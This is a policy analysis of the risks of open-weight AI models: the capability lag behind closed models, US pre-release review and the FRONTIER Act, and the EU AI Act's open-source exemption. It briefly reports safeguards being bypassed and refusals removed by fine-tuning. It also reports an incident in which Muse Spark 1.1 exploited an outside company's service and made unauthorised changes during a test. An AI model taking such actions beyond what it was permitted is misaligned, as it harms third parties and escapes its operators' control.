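The benefits need a baseline too, and NTIA applied the same conditions to them as to the risks. If a developer says its model adds little risk because a similar one is already available, the same reasoning implies that people already have much of the privacy and local control it would offer. The case for release is strongest when a model is much better than its predecessors at useful work and hardly any better at harmful work. That combination is difficult to achieve with cyber skills, because attackers and defenders use the same ones.

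Even with a baseline, whether a release is worthwhile can depend on a probability that nobody can measure. Suppose a release would bring benefits of $200 million a year and carries a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of a disaster costing $1 trillion. The expected harm is $100 million a year, so the release seems worthwhile. If the chance is really 1 in 1,000, the expected harm is $1 billion a year and the release is a bad idea. The people harmed in a disaster may also not be the ones who benefit from the release.

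The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says the benefits of open weights may outweigh the added risk for models that are not capable enough to be dangerous, depending on how much risk decision-makers will accept. Tse and colleagues cite this judgement in support of open weights but leave out the condition about capability, although their own framework is about the most capable models.

### The state of the evidence

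The *International AI Safety Report 2026* identifies a key gap in the evidence on how well technical safeguards prevent real-world misuse of open-weight models. It also describes marginal risk as hard to estimate, because a model's effect depends on how and where people use it.

Casper and colleagues likewise consider it unclear how much risk open-weight models add compared with closed ones. Özcan and colleagues note that nobody has yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models, but say this should not count as evidence of safety. That is a little too strong, because several years without a catastrophe are some evidence about the models available then, though much weaker evidence about a new model that can do things no earlier open-weight model could.

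Developers could provide better evidence than they do. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between January 2025 and April 2026. Only one followed all four evaluation practices the paper proposes, and most followed none. Tse and colleagues find that most current evaluations don't systematically compare a model with existing tools and closed models. Without that comparison, a developer may know how capable its model is but not how much risk releasing it would add.

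## How far open-weight models trail closed ones

The capability lag is the time between a closed model reaching some level of ability and an open-weight model matching it. Because of this lag, tests of the best closed models give early warning of what anyone may soon be able to download. If the lag is six months and a closed model released in January can break into a company network, hospitals, banks and software makers have until about July to prepare for people running an equally capable model with no filters or monitoring.

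In June 2026, leaders of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that AI was only months away from dramatically accelerating cyber threats. *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (Axios, 2026) reported the warning and called China's progress towards the frontier one of the biggest unknowns in AI security.

Anthropic tried to use the lag by restricting Claude Mythos Preview to trusted defenders in April 2026. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 less than five months later, in late August. Fasano and colleagues found that it can also build complete exploits by itself, and that simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64%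 to 100% of simulated tests. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but CAISI also assessed GLM-5.3 in September and rated it the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

Defenders need time to fix flaws as well as find them, because a published fix can help attackers until people install it. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page lists an October study in which GLM-5.3 was given security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users. The model turned them into working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

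### The UK study of hacking skills

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) measured the lag in hacking ability. AISI tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, each a candidate for the best open-weight model at hacking when it was released, and looked for earlier closed models that had done about as well.

The first part of the study used 70 short tasks, such as exploiting a software flaw, attacking a website or working out what a program does without its source code. The institute rated 18 of them as suitable for a technical person with little security experience, 25 for an apprentice, 19 for a practitioner and 8 for an expert with at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

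The second part used The Last Ones, the 32-step simulated attack on a company network. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens, and the institute compared how far the models got on average.

| | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Closest closed model on the short tasks | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, 4 months older | Opus 4.5, 5 months older |
| Closest closed model on The Last Ones | Opus 4.5, just under 7 months older | Did worse than Sonnet 4.5, 7 months older |
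| Cost of a 100-million-token run | $46 | $1.19 |
| Cost per short task that both models always solved | $6.12 (Opus 4.6: $15.17) | $0.28 (Opus 4.5: $12.50) |

UK AISI put the lag at 4 to 7 months. Its earlier internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025 had found a lag of 6 to 10 months. The new range slightly understates DeepSeek's lag. On The Last Ones, V4-Pro did worse than a model released seven months earlier that was not among the best at hacking, so its lag there was at least seven months.

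The short tasks provide stronger evidence than the simulated networks, because there are many of them and GLM-5.2 matched the same closed models at all four levels of difficulty. It still matched those models when the institute ran its full set of 96 tasks with 50 million tokens each. The institute has only a few simulated networks. On one of them, The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. The institute couldn't tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or had trouble sustaining a long plan.

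The low prices of open-weight models could matter as much as their lag. A full run with Opus 4.5 or 4.6 cost about $85, enough for about 70 runs with V4-Pro. Extra runs help little if the model gets stuck at the same step every time, but they help with tasks it sometimes solves. The institute calculated these costs from the developers' advertised prices but ran the open-weight models through other companies, so an attacker's costs could differ.

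UK AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models because it did not adapt its methods to get the most out of them. It also warned against applying the result to skills other than hacking, and against assuming that open-weight models would soon match the large improvements Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

### CAISI's capability scale

CAISI combines many tests into a single score for each model, using a method that psychologists developed for marking exams. The method, item response theory, treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model has an ability, θ, and each task has a difficulty, δ. The chance that a model solves a task is

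p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A computer then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the models' results. This can fill gaps where a model did not take every test.

The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, which works out as e^(θ − δ). When CAISI compares two models on the same task, the difficulty cancels out, and the ratio of their odds depends only on the difference in ability. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) gives abilities in points, with 400 points for every tenfold increase in the odds:

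odds ratio = 10^(point difference ÷ 400)

A gap of 200 points means the stronger model's odds of solving a task are 10^0.5, or about 3.2, times the weaker model's. If the weaker model has a 50% chance, its odds are 1 to 1, so the stronger model's odds are 3.2 to 1, or a 76% chance. If the weaker model has a 10% chance, the stronger one has about a 26% chance. The same gap in points can therefore produce a large or small difference in success rates, depending on how hard the task is.

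CAISI gave DeepSeek V4 Pro 800 points in its spring 2026 evaluation. Opus 4.6 had 999 points, so its odds of solving a given task were about three times V4 Pro's. GPT-5.5 had 1,260, so its odds were about 14 times V4 Pro's.

These ratios are averages over very different skills. V4 Pro solved 46% of a set of abstract reasoning puzzles and Opus 4.6 solved 63%, but V4 Pro did better on one set of competition mathematics problems, by 97% to 92%. The points also measure only success on CAISI's tasks, so a model with ten times the odds of solving them is not ten times as harmful.

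CAISI converts a gap in scores into months by finding when the leading American models had a similar score. V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which was then eight months old. GLM-5.2, released in June, matched GPT-5.2 from December 2025 overall, a lag of six months. On CAISI's separate scale for cyber tasks, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6, a lag of four months. UK AISI found the same lag on its short tasks.

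CAISI's charts compare American models with Chinese ones, not closed models with open-weight ones. The two comparisons are similar now because the best Chinese models are mostly open-weight, but they would diverge if Chinese companies stopped publishing weights or an American open-weight model took the lead.

The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* interpreted the V4 Pro results as a sign that Chinese models were losing ground. CAISI itself described a fairly steady American lead of about eight months, and within two months GLM-5.2 came closer than that. But if the best closed models start improving faster, the gap in ability scores will grow even if open-weight models stay six months behind.

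### Why the estimates differ

Researchers have estimated GLM-5.2's lag in several ways. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) calculates it from the general index in the table, which comes from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. CAISI's assessment quotes Z.ai's own claim about coding.

| Test of GLM-5.2 | Closed model it matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Z.ai's coding results | Between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 | 2 months or less |
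| Artificial Analysis general index | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| UK AISI's short hacking tasks | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| CAISI's cyber scale | Opus 4.6 | About 4 months |
| CAISI's overall scale | GPT-5.2 | About 6 months |
| UK AISI's The Last Ones | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |

Estimates of the gap differ partly because they use different tasks. GLM-5.2 was further behind on a long attack than on short hacking tasks, even though the same institute ran both tests. Open-weight models also trailed by about seven months on Epoch AI's test of whether models can follow the assembly of IKEA furniture from photographs.

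Developers can also tune a model to well-known public tests, which raises its scores on those tests more than its ability on other tasks. On the tests DeepSeek chose, V4 Pro matched models about two months old, while CAISI's tests put it eight months behind. CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results, and two of them used non-public tasks. On one of these two, which asks a model to rewrite programs in another language, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and Opus 4.8 scored 61%. That gap casts doubt on Z.ai's claim. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in *Import AI 465* that he suspected similar tuning in Kimi K3 after noticing some brittleness in the model.

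The measured lag also depends on how testers define a match. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many public tests into one index and found an average lag of four months between January and May 2026. It counted an open-weight model as caught up unless the closed model was better by a statistically significant margin. When it required the open-weight model to have the higher score, the average rose to six months. Epoch AI's earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months. Its general index therefore doesn't show the narrowing that UK AISI found for hacking.

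The gap also depends on when it is measured. Raschka (2026) calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind the best public closed models when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. By 3 December the gap had grown to 93 days because no better open-weight model had appeared. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, was about six months behind.

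Raschka measures the lag from the day a closed model first equalled or beat the open-weight model's score. This can make the lag look short. Suppose the best closed model scores 50 in January, its successor scores 60 in April, and an open-weight model scores 55 in July. Raschka's method gives a lag of three months, but the open-weight model has matched only the January model, which is six months old.

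Elicitation can raise or lower the scores. CAISI used a special prompt from Z.ai for the mathematics tests, and GLM-5.2 scored 5–10% lower without it. Testers can therefore create part of a gap by spending more effort on one model than on another.

A developer can also train its model on a closed model's answers, a method called distillation. The Decoder suggests that this could explain why Kimi K3 did well on general tests but poorly at developing exploits. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so anyone copying Claude's answers would collect few examples of that skill. The explanation is plausible but unproven, and less convincing for GLM-5.3, which is good at exploits. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* offers a simpler one for that model: Z.ai has worked on the GLM series since 2021 and is very good at it.

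Estimates from outside government of the lag in hacking ability are close to UK AISI's. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that GLM-5.3 was 6 to 7 months behind closed models on Epoch AI's cyber index. GLM-5.3 was released in August, so that lag puts it level with closed models from January or February, before Mythos Preview existed. It may therefore have the same kind of hacking skill as Mythos Preview, but at a lower level. A study that rated hacking tasks by how long they take human experts found a lag of 5.7 months for the older GLM-5, according to a summary by 4o4-ai.

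All of these figures count from the release of a closed model. Epoch AI notes that companies don't always release their best models, so the true gap between leading laboratories and open-weight developers is probably larger. Governments that test closed models before release also get some extra warning.

### The newest closed models

In July it was unclear whether open-weight models would keep up after the jump in hacking ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made, but by December they largely had. Kimi K3.1 Pro did about as well as Claude Mythos 5 on UK AISI's new simulated networks, roughly five months after Mythos 5 came out in June. UK AISI concluded that the lag had "broadly held" while downloadable models had become better at hacking.

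Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot measured K3.1 Pro's ability to write working exploits and deliberately reduced it before publishing the weights. Without that reduction, the model might have come closer to closed models. If Moonshot did this with extra training at the end, someone with the weights may be able to restore some of the ability.

No open-weight model has matched the newest closed ones. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into Zero Energy, UK AISI's hardest network, where K3.1 Pro and Mythos 5 failed. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open-weight models to reach the level of today's best closed models in 2027, Martin reports. Adding a lag of four to seven months to the December results gives April to July 2027. This estimate is rough because it assumes that a pattern seen in a handful of models will continue.

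### Biology

The hacking figures can't be applied to biology, because UK AISI's study covered only cyber tasks. In CAISI's biology test, GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than the American models, but CAISI did not check whether the answers were right, so the test did not measure ability.

CAISI's overall scale includes general science questions, some about biology. On one graduate-level set, GLM-5.2 scored 91%, about the same as Opus 4.8 and four points below GPT-5.5. When every model scores above 90%, the test can't show much difference between them. It also doesn't cover the practical laboratory knowledge that someone making a weapon would need.

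OpenAI's 2025 tests of gpt-oss come closer to measuring a lag in dangerous biology capabilities. After malicious fine-tuning, gpt-oss did about as well on SecureBio's tests as o3, a closed model released less than four months before gpt-oss. But the comparison is between a specially trained version of gpt-oss and an ordinary version of o3, and both models came from OpenAI.

The lag could be longer or shorter in biology than in hacking. Hacking draws heavily on programming, a skill that nearly every AI developer tries to improve in its models because customers pay for it. Fewer customers need specialist virology, and some developers remove such material from their training data, which could leave open-weight models further behind. But a small group with good data could fine-tune a published model on the missing subject without waiting for the next release.

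## Should open-weight models go through pre-release review?

In a pre-release review, a government tests a model before its developer offers it to other people. Testing can prevent more harm if the developer plans to publish the weights, because the developer can't withdraw them afterwards. But officials may learn less about the versions people will eventually run, because anyone can alter a published model. The United States has a voluntary review for models with advanced hacking abilities, and officials have reportedly changed their minds about whether open-weight models belong in it.

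### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, 60 days to design the review. CAISI was already testing unreleased models under agreements with five companies, but the order gave CAISI's parent agency, NIST, only a consulting role.

Under the White House order, the agencies must develop classified tests of how well a model can hack and decide what result makes a model a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models qualify. A developer can ask for a decision while it is still working on a model, then give the government access for up to 30 days. Officials and the developer can also choose "trusted partners", who get the model early to help protect critical infrastructure such as hospitals and utilities.

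The 30 days come before the release to those partners, not before the public release. This sequence suits closed models, which developers can easily offer to a few organisations first. The developer of an open-weight model would have to hold back the weights while its partners used the model, as Z.ai did for two weeks with GLM-5.3.

Every step is voluntary, and the order creates no licensing power. Officials who find that a model is dangerous can warn its developer, but they can't use the order to stop the release.

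The benchmark covers only hacking, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking would not qualify. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies other possible gaps: major developers might decline to take part, the agencies might define covered models too narrowly, or the review might be too short to find the risks.

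The order does not distinguish between open-weight and closed models. The exemption appeared two months later, in the framework the agencies wrote to carry out the order.

### The August framework

On 4 August 2026, White House officials showed the framework to companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia. They did not publish it, so the public knows about it only through people who attended the meetings or heard about them afterwards.

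According to Axios' *Scoop*, the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either. It excludes open models and states that nothing in it should restrict them after release. Officials encouraged companies to submit versions close to the ones they planned to launch. During the review, the model would stay in a high-security environment with detailed records of who used it. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, takes one reported condition to mean that even the developer's staff would have limited access during that time.

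MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, attributes the exemption partly to a campaign led by Nvidia and a new group called the Little Tech Association. They were responding to officials who had suggested export controls and other restrictions on Chinese open models. Nvidia makes the chips that most AI models run on and also develops open-weight models. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump and two cabinet secretaries the week before the framework meeting. The timing suggests that Huang's meeting may have influenced the exemption but doesn't prove it.

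The exemption was provisional from the start. Mitchell's sources said officials told the companies on 4 August that they were considering adding open-weight models. PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) cites a 12 August WIRED report that the White House was preparing to include open models once they reached frontier-level capabilities.

### The position in December 2026

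It is still not publicly clear whether the White House made that change. CBS News (2026) reported on 10 September that the framework remained unpublished. On 13 October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed which models the framework covers as unknown to the public. No later announcement appears to have settled the matter.

The review framework's secrecy affects open-weight developers. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that most open-source developers were left out of the August preview and that a coalition of left- and right-wing groups wants the framework published. A company that hasn't seen the rules can't tell whether its next model would qualify. There is a good reason to keep the benchmark tasks secret, since a developer who knew them could train a model to do badly on them. But that doesn't justify hiding who can take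 part or what happens during a review.

A published framework would still do little about Chinese models, because it relies on developers volunteering. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy said in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for Kimi K3 or Qwen.

### The FRONTIER Act

A government can support open models and still test them. The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* encouraged companies to develop open-source and open-weight models. According to a summary by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, the plan also called for CAISI to lead evaluations of frontier models for national security risks, on the grounds that the risks of American frontier models preview what adversaries will soon be able to do.

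The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would apply the same rules to open-weight and closed models. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July with four other members. It would cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, including any later fine-tuning by the developer. The duties would increase with the size of the company.

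| Developer | Main duties |
|---|---|
| Any developer of a frontier model | Publish a report on the model, including any risk assessments, no later than its release, and report serious safety incidents |
| Large: revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development over three years | Also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, register with the government, and pay for a yearly outside audit |
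| Very large: revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development over three years | Also have a government-licensed organisation assess whether its protections are adequate, at least every six months |

The bill lists releasing a model's weights as an example of a substantial modification, so a company that had sold access to a model through an API would need a new report if it later published the weights. But it could publish the report and the weights on the same day. The bill makes developers disclose what they tested, but it doesn't give the government time to test the model before release.

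The threshold would also leave out many open-weight models. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million chip-hours to train. That type of chip can do at most about 10¹⁵ calculations a second in a common training format. At that rate, training would have taken less than 8 × 10²⁴ calculations, which is under a tenth of the threshold.

The Commerce Secretary could issue an emergency order suspending or restricting a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, with renewals. The orders would cover modified copies but bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act with them. Someone unconnected with the developer who had already downloaded the weights could apparently keep using them.

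The bill also lets developers disregard some information when they assess catastrophic risk. They can disregard information that is publicly available from a source other than a foundation model, such as a textbook, but not information that is available merely because a rival's model already provides it. This is close to a "pre-AI baseline", the term used in the debate over marginal risk, and it prevents each release from making the next one look safer.

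OpenAI supports the FRONTIER Act's requirement for independent audits, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* (2026). Kelley's *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (2026) reported that in August one of the bill's sponsors was pressing for a committee vote and for new language on keeping models contained during tests. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists no action on the bill after its referral to two House committees on 23 July. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) found that 11 other AI measures had cleared committee, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September.

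### The case for an exemption

Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher, defends the exemption for open-weight models in the Washington Examiner article *Trump’s AI exemption isn’t an oversight gap* (2026). He notes that a closed developer submits roughly the model its customers will use, whereas people who download an open-weight model can fine-tune it, compress it and connect it to new tools. He argues that a federal test could therefore be out of date within days, and users might wrongly believe that the government had approved the version they were running.

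This is a good argument against relying on tests of refusals, which someone with the weights can remove in minutes. But the order's benchmark measures hacking ability. If a model can break into a network when officials test it, it will still be able to after someone removes its refusals. A finding that a model is bad at hacking is less reliable, because fine-tuning might later improve it. Officials can reduce that uncertainty by fine-tuning the model themselves, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

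MacCarthy instead points out that people can also get around a closed model's safeguards, for example by fine-tuning it or by training another model on its answers. This reply is weaker, because a closed developer can refuse a fine-tuning job, and a model trained on Claude's answers is a different model from Claude.

Oktenli also worries about small developers. Large companies can pay for months of legal and compliance work, but a start-up or university group may not be able to. A month's wait would hurt a company with one product more than it would hurt Google, particularly if the smaller company's staff couldn't use the model in the meantime.

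But few small developers would have a model that qualified. The review covers only the most advanced models, and Axios' sources expected it to leave out many companies with less advanced systems. The companies most likely to publish a model advanced enough to qualify are large or well funded, and the review lasts at most 30 days. An exemption could also harm the developers it is supposed to protect. Nolan reports that some of them fear customers will prefer closed models that look "government-approved". Clear thresholds would help small companies more, because those companies could tell in advance that the review didn't apply to them.

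Another argument against pre-release review is that open-weight models lag behind the best closed models in capability. In 2024, NTIA treated closed models as a good guide to what open ones would later be able to do. If officials have already tested the best closed models, they may learn little from testing an open-weight model that is several months behind.

Open-weight models that are too far behind to be dangerous won't reach the threshold for review, so an exemption would matter only for those that do. Officials also can't tell from the lag which model will catch up, or when. And a model can be behind the frontier and still be dangerous. The open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, matched the older Claude Mythos 5 on UK hacking tests. Both models might meet a threshold defined as the ability to break into a certain kind of network. But if the threshold required "state-of-the-art" ability,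 Kimi K3.1 Pro might never meet it, because stronger closed models would already have appeared.

The argument about China has the most political support. Oktenli expects China to gain from any policy that makes American open models slower, more expensive or less predictable to release. Members of Congress have similar concerns. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes a bill to promote American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. Chinese companies already lead in open weights, so businesses that want a downloadable model can use a Chinese one if American releases slow down.

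A delay of up to 30 days for a few models would be a real but fairly small drawback. In early December the leading American open-weight model was about six months behind the best closed models, so a month's review would not be the main reason American companies trail. Chinese developers and hackers can also download American weights, so an American company that published a model with unprecedented hacking abilities would give them those abilities too.

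A review that covered American open-weight models but missed the stronger Chinese ones would still be odd. CAISI can test the Chinese models, but usually only after release. MacCarthy would make safety testing a condition of selling or offering any model in the United States, open or closed, American or foreign. He argues that this would also give the US government more leverage in AI safety talks with China. His proposal would require compulsory powers that the executive order doesn't provide.

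Oktenli's last argument is that risk arises when people put a model to use. A model stored on a website can't do anything by itself, but an AI agent with passwords, a web browser and access to a company's network can. He therefore wants officials to test complete systems, including their tools and permissions, and to focus on those that a developer controls.

Testing the complete AI system, including its tools, would be a sensible way to prevent accidents. A bank that wants to know whether its AI agent could delete customer records can show testers exactly what it has built. But a criminal won't submit an attack system for testing, so officials concerned about deliberate misuse have to test the model before release and guess what tools people will add.

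Oktenli wants open-weight developers to publish evaluations that others can repeat, and concludes that capability should trigger scrutiny. A voluntary test of the most capable open-weight models would fit that principle better than exempting all open-weight models.

### The case for inclusion

A model's abilities depend mainly on its weights, and publishing the weights doesn't change those abilities. MacCarthy therefore treats publication as a separate business decision that shouldn't affect whether a company has to reduce its model's risks. If a closed model's hacking skills are worrying enough for the NSA to examine, the same skills should be worrying in a model anyone can download.

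However, hacking with a model takes good tools and a lot of computing power as well as the weights, and a criminal may find it easier to misuse a cheap online service than to run a model with trillions of weights. Officials will also miss some of what a model can do, but this is equally true of closed and open-weight models.

The government can act against a closed model after its release. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Trump administration has required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. For an open-weight model, a test before release may be the last chance to find a problem while the developer can still act on it.

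The permanence of an open-weight release could also make officials too cautious. They would be blamed for a disaster but get no credit for a useful model, so they have reason to keep asking for more tests. The order limits this problem by capping the review at 30 days and giving officials no veto. A compulsory system would need a similar limit and a way for developers to appeal.

Including open-weight models in the review would also avoid rewarding companies for releasing weights. Suppose two companies have equally capable models, and one plans to sell access while the other plans to release the weights. If only the first faces a month of government testing, the second can get to market sooner, even though its release is harder to reverse. Nolan reports that some people see the exclusion of open-weight models as an advantage for companies trying to catch up with the leaders.

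Although the review is voluntary, companies may find it hard to decline, which would strengthen that incentive by making an exemption more valuable. MacCarthy calls the framework "voluntary in name only", because a company that refused could face export controls or other government action. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), which relays American press reports, also mentions industry representatives who think it risky to release a model without the review. Even so, a company would give up much of its income by publishing a model it could have sold, which weakens the incentive.

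### Muse Spark

The rules could, for example, treat two versions of Meta's Muse Spark model differently. Muse Spark 1.1 is closed, and Meta began offering it through an API on 9 July 2026. According to MacCarthy, Meta was planning in August to publish the weights of a newer version, Muse Spark 1.2.

On 5 August, Meta disclosed that version 1.1 had broken into another company's systems during a cybersecurity test. Irregular, the company running the test, had mistakenly given the model access to the internet. The model found and exploited a flaw in an outside service, then made unauthorised changes there. Irregular emphasised that the model had not escaped from a closed environment.

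| Rules | A closed version | A version with published weights |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | Can have a review if the NSA rates its hacking ability highly enough | The same |
| August framework, as first reported | Can have a review if it is state of the art and a national security risk | Left out |
| The change WIRED reported | As above | Can have a review at frontier level |
| FRONTIER Act, if it passed | Needs a public report if its training exceeded 10²⁶ calculations | The same, and a new report if the weights follow later |

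Meta is almost certainly big enough to fall into the bill's top tier, so a licensed outside organisation would also have to assess its protections for both versions.

The incident gives officials a reason to test version 1.2, because a new version of a model that can exploit a real flaw is likely to have the same ability. MacCarthy argues that it makes no sense to exempt version 1.2 from tests that version 1.1 would face just because Meta plans to publish the weights. He is right about the model's abilities, but a review wouldn't prevent every accident. The July test went wrong because of how Irregular had set up its network, and someone who downloaded version 1.2 could make the same mistake even if the government had tested the model thoroughly.

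Version 1.1 also isn't evidence that the exemption let a dangerous model through. It came out nearly four weeks before officials presented the framework, and nobody outside the government knows whether either version would meet the threshold. Dividing models into open and closed is also difficult in practice, because a company could launch a model through an API and publish the weights later, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3 after 11 days. Press accounts of the framework don't explain whether officials would have treated such a model as open, closed, or closed until its weights were published.

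### What a test is worth

A test is more valuable if the harm it prevents would have gone on for longer. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a model has a dangerous ability, which would cause one unit of harm a month, and that a test catches 80% of such cases. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) If the developer always fixes or cancels a release when the test finds a problem, then:

value of the test = chance of danger × chance of catching it × harm per month × months of harm prevented

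Without a test, the developer of a closed model notices the problem and withdraws the model after two months, but an open-weight model causes harm for 24 months, until better defences make it harmless.

| Model | Harm lasts | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|
| Closed | 2 months | 0.05 × 0.80 × 1 × 2 = 0.08 units |
| Open-weight | 24 months | 0.05 × 0.80 × 1 × 24 = 0.96 units |
| Open-weight, with an equivalent model available after 5 months | 5 months | 0.05 × 0.80 × 1 × 5 = 0.20 units |

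In the second case, the test is worth 12 times as much for the open-weight model as for the closed one, assuming nobody else publishes anything similar for two years. If a rival will publish an equivalent model after five months, stopping the first release prevents only five months of harm, so the test is worth 2.5 times as much for the open-weight model. If the rival is only two months behind, the test is worth the same for both models.

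The calculation supports one argument for an exemption, that a test achieves less when competitors are close behind. But even with a five-month lag, testing the open-weight model achieves more than testing the closed one. This remains true if later fine-tuning makes the test less reliable, as long as it still catches at least 32% of dangerous cases.

The result depends on what the rival does. The two tests together prevent more than five months of harm if the rival's model is also tested and held back, but not if the rival is a Chinese company outside the review. The example also assumes that the closed model does as much harm each month as the open-weight one. Monitoring and account bans would probably reduce the closed model's harm, which would make the difference between the two larger.

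Testing can also delay a model's benefits. Suppose a review delays release by a month, and a month of use would bring 0.1 units of benefit. In the five-month case, the test is still worthwhile because it prevents 0.20 units of expected harm. If a month of use would bring 0.3 units, the lost benefit would exceed the harm prevented. Testing while the developer finishes its own launch preparations would shorten the delay, but officials have asked for versions that are nearly ready for release.

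Tests also produce false alarms. Suppose 50 of 1,000 models are dangerous, and a test catches 40 of them but also wrongly flags 95 (10%) of the 950 safe ones. Only 40 of the 135 flagged models, or about 30%, are then dangerous. A closed developer can respond to a doubtful result by launching with extra monitoring. A developer that wants to publish weights can do this only by offering an API first, so a false alarm may harm it more. This is a reason to repeat a test that finds a problem before acting on the result.

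### Making a review useful for open weights

The stronger case is for reviewing open-weight models that meet the same threshold for hacking ability as closed ones, and exempting the rest. That would spare nearly all small developers while covering the releases that nobody can reverse. Deleting the exemption for open-weight models would not be enough, though, because the review was designed for closed models.

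Officials would need to test versions of each model with the refusals removed and, for the most capable models, versions fine-tuned for hacking. Thirty days may be too short to do that well, so developers would have to share their own worst-case tests. The threshold for review would have to be based on what a model can do, since "state-of-the-art" changes whenever a better closed model appears. If a company planned to offer an API first, officials could continue testing until it published the weights.

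Reviewers would also need to protect the weights from theft. The Congressional Research Service warns that collecting sensitive details about models in federal systems could attract attackers. Theft matters less if the developer is about to publish the weights, unless the test results lead the developer to withhold them.

The government could use a bad test result even if the developer released the model anyway. Officials could warn software makers and hospitals about the kinds of attack to expect, and trusted partners could use the model to find flaws before it became public. But under the order, the developer would decide whether to publish the weights.

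## The open-source exemption in the EU AI Act

Unlike the voluntary American review, the EU AI Act is binding law. It covers general-purpose models, which can do many tasks, and places most duties on the "provider", usually the developer, wherever it is based. Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt from some of these duties, unless the model poses "systemic risk", the Act's term for the large-scale dangers of the most capable models.

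### What the exemption removes

A model generally counts as general-purpose if it took more than 10²³ calculations to train and can produce language or turn text into images or video, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The European Commission's *Article 53* page lists what its provider normally has to do:

- write technical documentation, including how it trained and tested the model and what the tests found, and give it to the authorities on request (Article 53(1)(a))
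- tell companies that build products on the model what it can and can't do (Article 53(1)(b))
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which includes respecting rights holders who have opted out (Article 53(1)(c))
- publish a summary of the content it used for training (Article 53(1)(d)).

Article 54 also requires a provider from outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it, whom the authorities can contact.

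Articles 53(2) and 54(6) exempt open-source providers from having to write technical documentation, give information to other companies or appoint a representative in the EU. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The European Commission (2025) explains in its guidelines on general-purpose models that these two duties remain because publishing a model doesn't necessarily reveal much about its training data or whether the developer respected copyright.

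The AI Act's safety duties for models with systemic risk apply to open-weight and closed models alike. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the amended Act, includes these duties in Article 55. Providers must evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave), and reduce any systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect the model and its hardware from attack. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

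### Two invented models

Suppose a Canadian company publishes two language models, Wren and Heron, under a permissive licence. Wren has 30 billion weights and learned from 15 trillion tokens of text. Heron has 200 billion weights and learned from 20 trillion tokens. For models that use all their weights on every token, the guidelines estimate the number of training calculations as

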